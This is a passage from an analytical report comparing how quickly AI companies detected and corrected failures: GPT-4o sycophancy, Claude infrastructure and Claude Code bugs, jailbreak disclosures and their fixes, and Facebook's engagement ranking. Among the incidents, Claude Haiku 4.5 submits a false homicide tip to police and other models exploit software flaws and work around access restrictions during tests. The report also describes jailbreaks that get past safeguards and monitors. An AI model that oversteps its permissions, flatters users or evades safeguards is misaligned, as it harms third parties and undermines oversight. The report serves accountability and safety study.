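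The experts' warning was less specific than it can seem in hindsight. Some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much weight such a comment deserved at the time.

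### The older problem of sycophancy

Restoring the old version corrected one release, but OpenAI already knew about the wider problem. It had published guidelines against sycophancy in its models, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release checks did not yet include their work. Georgetown Law also cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often scored a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a more accurate one. One likely cause of the April failure was therefore publicly known more than 15 months before it happened.

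OpenAI's account suggests why nobody had turned this knowledge into a test. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company tracked other problems, such as invented facts, mainly to measure overall progress. The company also says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. Staff throughout the company could therefore worry about a flattering tone without having grounds to stop a launch.

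After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. The brief quotes Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo as saying that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Unlike the rollback, the wider problem has no clear end date.

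Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The allegations go well beyond one update, but any internal documents that emerge from the cases could show when staff first raised concerns about sycophancy, which the post-mortem does not.

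### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025 some of Anthropic's users noticed that Claude's answers were getting worse. The company traced this to bugs in the systems that run its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes three separate bugs that overlapped in time. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and tries to provide the same quality on all of them.

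A routing error sent some requests meant for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The error was connected with the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (2025), it began on 5 August and became more common from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

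On 25 August a wrong setting on some TPU servers began to corrupt answers as the models generated them. It affected the Opus 4 and 4.1 models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The remaining fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the compiler bug disrupted the step that identifies the most likely tokens. It affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. The bug had been dormant in the compiler before it affected any answers.

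According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began complaining in early August, but the company only started investigating late in the month, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Anthropic says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. This is plausible, because the routing error, one of the three issues, affected only a small percentage of requests at first. Still, the investigation began roughly three weeks into the five and a half weeks between the start of the routing error and the last fix.

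The bugs were hard to diagnose because each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. They were three separate failure patterns, since no single fix would have stopped them all, although to users they looked like one decline in Claude's quality. On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had resolved two issues and was still watching for reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later it said it had found the root causes and put a mitigation in place for each. The post-mortem followed on 17 September and listed three bugs, one of which had affected Opus 4.1.

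Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline. Willison (2025), in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that grades only the final answer will pass a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it, although a user watching would notice the mistake. Average scores can also hide rare faults. A bug that ruins one answer in a hundred lowers the average by at most one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for chance.

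InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests. A unit test runs one small piece of code and compares the result with a known answer. Hearn's criticism applies well to the compiler bug, since a unit test could have checked the choice of tokens directly, without waiting for the quality of whole answers to fall. It applies less well to the routing error, because each server could have passed its own tests and still received requests meant for another.

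### Privacy as a barrier to diagnosis

Anthropic's engineers also had trouble seeing the bad answers because the company's privacy controls limit how and when they can read conversations with Claude, particularly those users have not submitted as feedback. According to a passage Willison quotes, this "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". Unlike Waymo's engineers, who could review the records of their own cars, Anthropic's engineers often had a complaint but not the conversation that prompted it.

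Privacy controls that limit engineers' access to conversations hinder diagnosis more than detection. A company can count complaints without reading conversations, but it usually needs examples to find out why the answers are bad. Removing the controls would speed up repairs but seriously harm privacy, because people tell chatbots things they would not want an engineer to read. Anthropic instead promised to develop better tools for investigating the feedback users choose to send, without sacrificing privacy.

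Companies that rely on submitted feedback hear only from users who know how to send it and think it worth the trouble. If someone gets a poor answer and gives up on the product without reporting it, engineers have nothing to examine. Software that searches conversations without showing them to staff could fill part of that gap, but a fault that nobody has yet described is hard to search for.

### Claude Code and the lessons of 2025

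Six months later, users began complaining about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software with Claude. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes made between early March and mid-April 2026.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Claude generally gives better answers when it reasons for longer, but some users had found the wait so long that the program seemed frozen. A message in the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, so Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people left it on medium. Anthropic raised the default on 7 April, after 34 days. It had little to diagnose, because it knew what it had changed and users had reported the effect. The delay came from trying a smaller remedy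 before abandoning the original decision.

On 26 March the company introduced a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the deletion happened at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it become forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for engineers to reproduce. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the change.

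On 16 April, Anthropic released its Opus 4.7 model and added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It might have stayed much longer if they had not already been investigating other problems.

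After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them in more places. There are some signs that it had learned from those bugs. This time it started investigating in early March, within days of the first change, whereas in 2025 it had waited about three weeks. It also says it could immediately confirm that the systems serving its models, where the 2025 bugs had occurred, were unaffected. This suggests it had improved its checks on those systems, although the company does not say so.

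Anthropic had not solved the same problems in Claude Code, the product built on top of its models. The early complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and the evaluations again failed to reproduce what users described. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* points out that staff were using different versions of the tool from the public. Starting earlier therefore did not lead to a quick correction. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It also plans to test every change to the system prompt more widely and to release risky changes gradually.

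Anthropic's remedies also include better automated code review. When given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug in the change that had caused it, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. But the engineers who set up this test already knew that the change contained a bug. Anthropic doesn't say how often the reviewer raises false alarms about harmless changes, which one would also need to know to judge how useful it would be in practice.

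Users were angry about the company's silence as well as the faults. Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by the company's early replies and that several had cancelled their subscriptions. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says the company silently degraded the tool for seven weeks. That is an unfair description of the change in reasoning effort, which the company told users about in the product. LeadDev argues more convincingly that developers need information while a problem is happening. A developer who had known in March that others were seeing the same decline could have stopped looking for the fault in their own work.

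InfoQ also reports that one commenter suspected Anthropic of deleting old reasoning to save money and using waiting times as an excuse. The intended change could have reduced computing, but the bug increased it because requests could no longer reuse stored work. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. The bug is therefore poor evidence of deliberate cost-cutting, even if cost was one reason for the original change.

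Some users investigated for themselves. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. The post-mortem does not confirm everything in Laurenzo's audit, but the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found. Users can get around the privacy barrier this way because they are free to examine and share their own records. Another user reported that the instructions to keep answers short were still in the system prompt after the company said it had withdrawn them. If that is right, the fix was incomplete, but the claim rests on one person's account.

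### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page contained a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the website gave no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

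Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Detection therefore took 72 days and notification another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Investigators had not noticed the tip either, because it was marked as spam and never reached them. This kept it from wasting detectives' time, but it also removed the most likely way for someone outside the company to raise the alarm.

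The delay arose because it was hard to find one bad action in a vast number of records. Privacy cannot explain it, since the conversations came from Anthropic's own tests. The company had already met this problem when it looked for cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

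The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them, so some automation was unavoidable. Using Claude to check Claude is risky, though, because the reviewer may not flag behaviour that it would also judge acceptable.

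Anthropic reported on 9 September that this wider search had found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. The company discovered the false tip 19 days later. Based on its report, the search may not have included that test, or it may have found the tip and rated it less serious than a break-in.

Anthropic disclosed Claude's false tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report also covers other sensitive forms that Claude submitted, software flaws it exploited to run commands on servers, and restrictions it worked around to reach data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each government agency involved. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The company switched off live internet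 access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches these actions.

### Comparing the delays

The table counts days from the start of each failure, because the companies rarely give an exact date for the first warning.

| Failure | Start | First sign | Fix or restriction | Days | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April 2025 | Expert testers, before release | 29 April: old version restored | 5 | Decision, before release |
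| Three infrastructure bugs | 5 August 2025 | Users, early August | 12 September: all mitigated | 38 | Detection, then diagnosis |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | Users, soon after | 7 April: default raised | 34 | Decision |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users, date not given | 10 April: bug fixed | 15 | Diagnosis |
| Short-answer instruction | 16 April 2026 | Wider tests, by 20 April | 20 April: instruction withdrawn | 4 | Detection |
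| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | Test transcript, same day | By 9 October: internet access off | 83 | Detection |

These figures do not show which company is better at correcting failures. Anyone who talks to a flattering chatbot can notice the flattery, while the false tip was in a transcript that nobody had reason to open. The end dates also mark different kinds of correction, since OpenAI removed the faulty version but Anthropic only restricted the tests in which Claude had misbehaved. Anthropic had no earlier version to restore because it had not traced the behaviour to a particular update.

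Undoing a change took little time where it was possible. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o, and Anthropic withdrew the short-answer instruction as soon as a test showed the drop. Waymo, by contrast, spent 18 days validating and deploying its school-bus update. Chatbot companies can therefore respond to a rise in complaints after a release by restoring the previous version before they are certain of the cause, provided they know which release to suspect. Anthropic's changes overlapped, which made it hard to tell which one was responsible.

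### What the companies leave out

These accounts are most believable where they embarrass the company. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it launched GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, so the admission is probably true. Companies have more reason to be selective about what they knew earlier and who made the decisions. OpenAI does not say when the testers spoke up, how many did, or who approved the release. Georgetown Law asks who was accountable for authorising the release and what internal documents show the company already knew about the risks of sycophancy.

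OpenAI's stated cause may also be incomplete. In its post-mortem, the company attributes the failure to changes in training and mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy. But a Georgetown Law brief quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Both could have contributed. The brief also cites a Financial Times report from two weeks before the launch that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. The post-mortem does not mention this. More time might have let the testers work out what felt wrong, but it would not have helped the automated tests, since none of them measured sycophancy.

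Neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's account of Claude Code gives the number of people who complained or the number of conversations affected. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the early complaints really were too few to stand out, or how much harm a faster response would have prevented. Anthropic partly compensated all Claude Code subscribers by resetting their usage limits. Georgetown Law asks whether OpenAI told users who had received the sycophantic answers that those conversations could raise safety concerns.

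Companies also choose which failures to write about. When Anthropic said in 2025 that it does not typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, its users had been complaining for weeks. The Claude Code post-mortem also followed public complaints. These cases, like the recall filings, therefore cannot show how long a typical failure lasts.

In its October 2026 report, by contrast, Anthropic disclosed actions that the police, at least, had not noticed. It left the organisations unnamed, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police then identified themselves and published the dates on which Anthropic had found the tip and told them about it. Outsiders can therefore check Anthropic's delay in that case, but not in cases where the organisation has stayed anonymous.

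## Disclosure records of known jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to produce content its safeguards are meant to block, such as help with a cyberattack. Outsiders find many jailbreaks, and some report them to the developer, which sometimes establishes a date by which the company knew. Any delay after that date comes from the stages that follow detection. Public records usually give the date of the report but almost never the date of the fix.

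### A public method that lasted seven months

Fire, Elbazis and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University tested leading chatbots with a jailbreak that had been on Reddit for more than seven months, and many were still vulnerable (*Dark LLMs*, 2025). The team then developed a broader version that worked on nearly all the models. They reported it to several developers, both directly and through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Several companies never replied. Others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes and suggested another channel.

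The seven months are counted from a Reddit post, not from a report to a developer. Staff at the companies could easily have seen the method, since one Reddit forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 141,000 members, but Fire and colleagues do not show that any of them did. They also do not name the models that failed or report whether the broader version still worked some time after they disclosed it. The study is good evidence that publicity alone may not get a jailbreak fixed, but it cannot show how long a repair takes.

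### Two jailbreaks and seven developers

The CERT Coordination Center's note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (25 April 2025) is a rare public record of when several developers learned of the same jailbreaks. CERT, based at Carnegie Mellon University, has run coordinated disclosure for ordinary software since 1988. In this process, a researcher privately reports a flaw to those who can fix it, with an agreed date for making it public. The two jailbreaks worked on different companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. One affected eight services, and the other affected seven of those.

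| Developer | Date CERT notified it | Days until publication | Statement | Date of any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March | Not given |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None | Not given |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None | Not given |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None | Not given |

According to the note's summary, various vendors provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. The individual vendor entries do not support this. Only DeepSeek gave a statement, and CERT marked the status of the other six vendors as unknown. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but Microsoft has no entry.

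DeepSeek replied after 21 days that it considered the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture. It promised to keep improving its protections but didn't mention a specific fix. The other developers may well have changed something during those weeks, but readers of the note cannot tell which of them did, when, or whether it worked. CERT considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own, which may have given the companies little reason to hurry.

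The disclosure record for *Whisper Leak* (2025) is more precise. The paper describes a different kind of flaw, which lets an eavesdropper infer something about a conversation without reading it. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025 and later published the month in which four of them dealt with the flaw: OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. Some of the other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied.

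### Reports that fall outside the rules

A report can stall because the developer's rules exclude it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. More than a third had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 11 companies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them, whereas all nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Google explained that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully mitigating the problem may be infeasible. The point about sessions is reasonable when a jailbreak produces an offensive joke, but not when it produces instructions that help the user attack someone else.

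Some companies provide a separate address for reports that their bounty programs exclude. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used xAI's address for problems with its models to report a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The report included redacted evidence of guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that xAI sent only an automated reply. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) contains a similar disclosure record. The researchers wrote to Anthropic in April and again on 20 May 2026 without getting meaningful feedback, while OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the findings on.

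When a company does not respond to a jailbreak report, the person who sent it cannot tell whether anyone is dealing with it. This silence is a triage barrier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute, because a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They give no example of a company that stayed silent for this reason, and understaffing could also explain the silence.

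Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both companies require researchers to be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google relies on buttons in its products that let users flag a bad answer but not describe the method behind it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute (AISI) have both supported bounties for jailbreaks.

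### Reports from governments

Developers seem to respond much faster to government testers, whom they have often invited to look for faults. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a way past the protections on OpenAI's systems, and the company fixed the problem within one business day. The attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can patch directly, so it is not a fair comparison for jailbreaks that consist only of words.

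AISI's work with OpenAI in 2026 is a better comparison. Its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, so the correction is unconfirmed.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. In the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI reports that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate those specific jailbreaks. AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers could read the exact policy wording and the safety monitor's reasoning, so an ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer. Four private testing organisations also had access for more than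 a month from 3 June, and OpenAI mitigated all their findings before launch. A developer can evidently mitigate individual jailbreaks within weeks of a report when it wants the results before a release.

The 2026 repair with the clearest dates followed an order from the US government. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its order on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in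 *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic therefore had a fix at most 18 days after the order, and no customer could exploit the fault on Fable 5 in the meantime. But developers don't usually lose the whole service while a jailbreak remains open, so this case is weak evidence of how fast they act when someone they don't know reports one by email. On 30 June Anthropic also announced a public channel where researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement.

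### How much still works

Old jailbreaks have become much less reliable against the best-defended models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two models released six months apart. AISI broke the older one in about ten minutes with a public method it already knew, while the newer one took more than seven hours. AISI had still broken every model it had tried. Protection also varied by type of request, with one model resisting requests about biological misuse for about five hours and other harmful requests for about ten minutes.

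0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, tests new models against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. 0DIN sells a scanner for such faults and benefits from showing that they persist, so its evidence of improvement is more believable. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so the counts cannot be converted to rates.

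Other developers are further behind. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that Gleave leads, ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026 and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak for each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Some of the successful attacks used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, withstood everything FAR.AI tried, and FAR.AI estimated that breaking them this way would cost more than $14,000. This is consistent with AISI's earlier success against GPT-5.6, because AISI's testers had more access and OpenAI had since worked on those jailbreaks. A skilled team may still be able to break a model that resists a standard set of attacks.

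### Why these faults last

Blocking the reported wording of a jailbreak leaves other wordings usable. The measured delay therefore depends on how broadly a failure pattern is defined, as it did for Waymo's school-bus violations. OpenAI corrected several patterns before it launched GPT-5.6 if each pattern covers only the inputs that one filter can stop, but the fault was still uncorrected at launch if a pattern covers every way of getting the same forbidden help. Filters also miss some requests of kinds they should recognise. In OpenAI's evaluation, which used deliberately difficult examples, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system flagged 80.6% of the cyber cases.

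A developer could refuse more requests, but some of them would come from legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Even an accurate filter can block many more harmless requests than attacks. If one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, it will block about 100 harmless requests for every attack it could stop. This gives a company a good reason to delay a crude fix while it works on a narrower one.

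Many jailbreaks also affect several companies at once, and none of them is responsible for the whole problem. A 0DIN (2026) record lists 18 models from seven developers that shared one weakness. The record gives 15 July 2025 as the report date and 6 April 2026, 265 days later, as the publication date. It shows no repair date for any of the models. *Position* (2024) counts vulnerability ownership among AI security's unresolved problems, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Each developer can protect its own service, but attackers can then move to a competitor's. Non-disclosure agreements make this worse because a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may not be free to warn the others.

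Faults are harder to correct in models that people can download. Fire and colleagues point out that a developer cannot update a copy on someone's laptop. The developer can fix the next version, but existing copies keep the fault, so it has no correction time there.

Old faults can return in new models. Another record from 0DIN (2026) dates the report to 14 July 2025 but lists GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released later. The record does not show when OpenAI learned of the jailbreak, so the fault may have returned after a fix or may never have been fixed. A fix may not carry over partly because some of OpenAI's filters read a model's internal activity. That activity differs between models, so the company has to train and tune these filters for each one. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company took the sensible precaution of testing GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September,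 against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. It found Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Defect or limit

Developers and their critics disagree about whether jailbreaks are defects to be fixed or a limit of the technology to be managed. Anthropic took the second view when the government suspended Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any developer at present, and that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but AISI, which does not sell chatbots, had jailbroken every model it tested. MLCommons, which develops industry benchmarks, likewise holds that jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented", only made rarer and less harmful.

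On this view, a jailbreak's severity depends on how much it helps an attacker. Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5, so suspending Fable 5 did little to stop anyone who wanted to find them. It has proposed scoring jailbreaks by the capability they add, the number of tasks they work for, the effort needed to turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to obtain. A developer would then work on the most severe ones first and might reasonably leave trivial ones unfixed. Anthropic also required Fable 5 customers to accept 30-day data retention so that it could investigate jailbreaks. This requirement weakens the privacy protections that had slowed its diagnosis of earlier bugs.

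The best argument that jailbreaks are defects is that some developers' models are much harder to break than others. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost differed by a factor of more than a hundred, whereas a limit of the technology would be expected to affect competing models about equally. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' effort and investment, since more capable models were only slightly more resistant. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it identified belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already had a defence against. Landymore's article on the Ben-Gurion study, *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, quotes Peter Garraghan of Lancaster University, who wants companies to test language models as rigorously as other critical software.

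Anthropic and MLCommons are probably right that nobody can rule out new jailbreaks, but this does not justify leaving known ones open or refusing reports of them. A developer that can only reduce the problem still needs to know which jailbreaks work. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. When a serious jailbreak has a known defence, the evidence favours treating it as a defect and setting a date to fix it. A developer may reasonably leave a minor one unfixed if the fix would block too many harmless requests, but it should tell the person who reported it.

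### The missing repair times

No developer publishes yearly figures on how long jailbreaks take to fix, but such figures exist for ordinary software. In a sample of 1,417 security advisories, *SoK* (2026) found that the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These figures leave out unfixed flaws, but they show whether repairs are getting faster. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model.

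The available cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic's bounty programme forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all findings and communications. A researcher who emailed a developer and got no reply has signed no such agreement and can complain publicly. Jailbreaks that were fixed quickly are therefore more likely to stay secret than reports that went unanswered for a long time, so the public record may make developers look slower than they are.

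Dates alone would not be enough, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same input. A jailbreak that still worked a quarter of the time would fail every attempt in about 6% of ten-attempt tests, and a careless tester could declare it fixed. Even if a filter stopped 99% of attempts, a user who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, unless the developer noticed and blocked the account. A useful record would give the success rate and number of attempts before and after each fix, and include results from the same test on every later model.

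## Internal documents, court records and experiments on recommender systems

Chatbot companies publish very little about how they decide whether to fix a jailbreak. Much more is known about similar decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave US authorities thousands of internal documents, which journalists then obtained. Lawsuits have since made more internal documents public. In several cases, staff had already found a problem with the apps and proposed a change, so most of the delay came while executives decided whether to make it.

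### How ranking by predicted engagement works

When someone opens Facebook, software scores the available posts and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the software can use more than 10,000 signals to predict how the user will engage with each post. In simplified form, it multiplies the probability of each action by a weight Facebook chose, then adds the results. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are real and come from different dates. Facebook counted an emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, and even a one-word comment as 15 likes until 2020.

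| Post | Like (weight 1) | Emoji reaction (weight 5) | Comment (weight 15) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 4%, all "love" | 1% | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55 |
| Furious post about an election | 5% | 8%, all "angry" | 2% | 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.75 |

The furious post ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If angry reactions had a weight of zero, the post would score 0.35 and drop below the photo. But if the post were also twice as likely to draw a comment, it would score 0.65 and still rank first. People express anger in comments too, so changing one weight may have less effect than expected.

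A recommender system can harm users without setting off an alarm, because it is working as designed and a post that upsets people can improve the figures its designers use to judge success. Suppose a ranking change raises the share of users who have a bad experience in a given week from 10% to 10.5%. Among 100 million users, that is 500,000 more people, none of whom could know that the change was responsible. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need to survey about 58,000 users under each version of the ranking.

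Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Facebook tried to limit some harmful posts by halving the scores it used to rank them in the feed. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high would still appear at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

### The weight on anger

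In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by what it called "meaningful social interactions", a goal it had chosen the previous November. The new ranking favoured comments and conversations between friends and family. Staff put the first version together in just over a month, according to an internal note described in a CNN Business report that KEYT carried. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the change drew on a significant amount of research and that the company had tested several versions. She said it was not a "sea change", since likes, comments and shares already affected ranking.

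The extra weight on angry reactions came before this change, though it is often treated as part of it. Facebook added the weight because it wanted people to post and talk more, and it reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking "like". The table shows the history of the weight, based on the documents that Merrill and Oremus describe.

| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Event |
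|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Facebook gives all emoji reactions the same high weight |
| 2018 | 4 | It lowers the weight of all of them |
| April 2019 | 4 | It starts demoting posts that draw disproportionate anger |
| July 2019 | 4 | Staff propose cutting several reactions to one like or to nothing |
| Late 2019 | 4 | Staff raise the idea again, without success |
| 2020 | 1.5 | Facebook lowers the weight of all reactions again |
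| September 2020 | 0 | It stops counting anger and sets "love" and "sad" at 2 |

An employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague answered, "It's possible." The warning is undated, but if the employee wrote it in 2017, correction took about three years. It was only a suspicion at that stage, but in 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Another internal report that year, described by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the 2018 change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns.

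The July 2019 proposal would have been easy to carry out. The employee behind it expected it to raise fewer policy concerns than trying to identify toxic comments, which was also technically harder. The proposal depended on senior staff accepting different weights for different emotions, and at the last minute they declined to extend it worldwide. The documents do not name the person who decided. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". There was a reasonable case for caution, since some employees pointed out that anger is a normal emotion and can matter to protest movements against corrupt governments, although a weight of four was no more neutral than a weight of zero.

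When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in ranking posts, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before. Delaying the change for 14 months after it was first proposed had therefore protected no measurable engagement. Facebook could have learned this in 2019 by testing a lower weight for angry reactions on a sample of users.

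### When a fix threatened the metric

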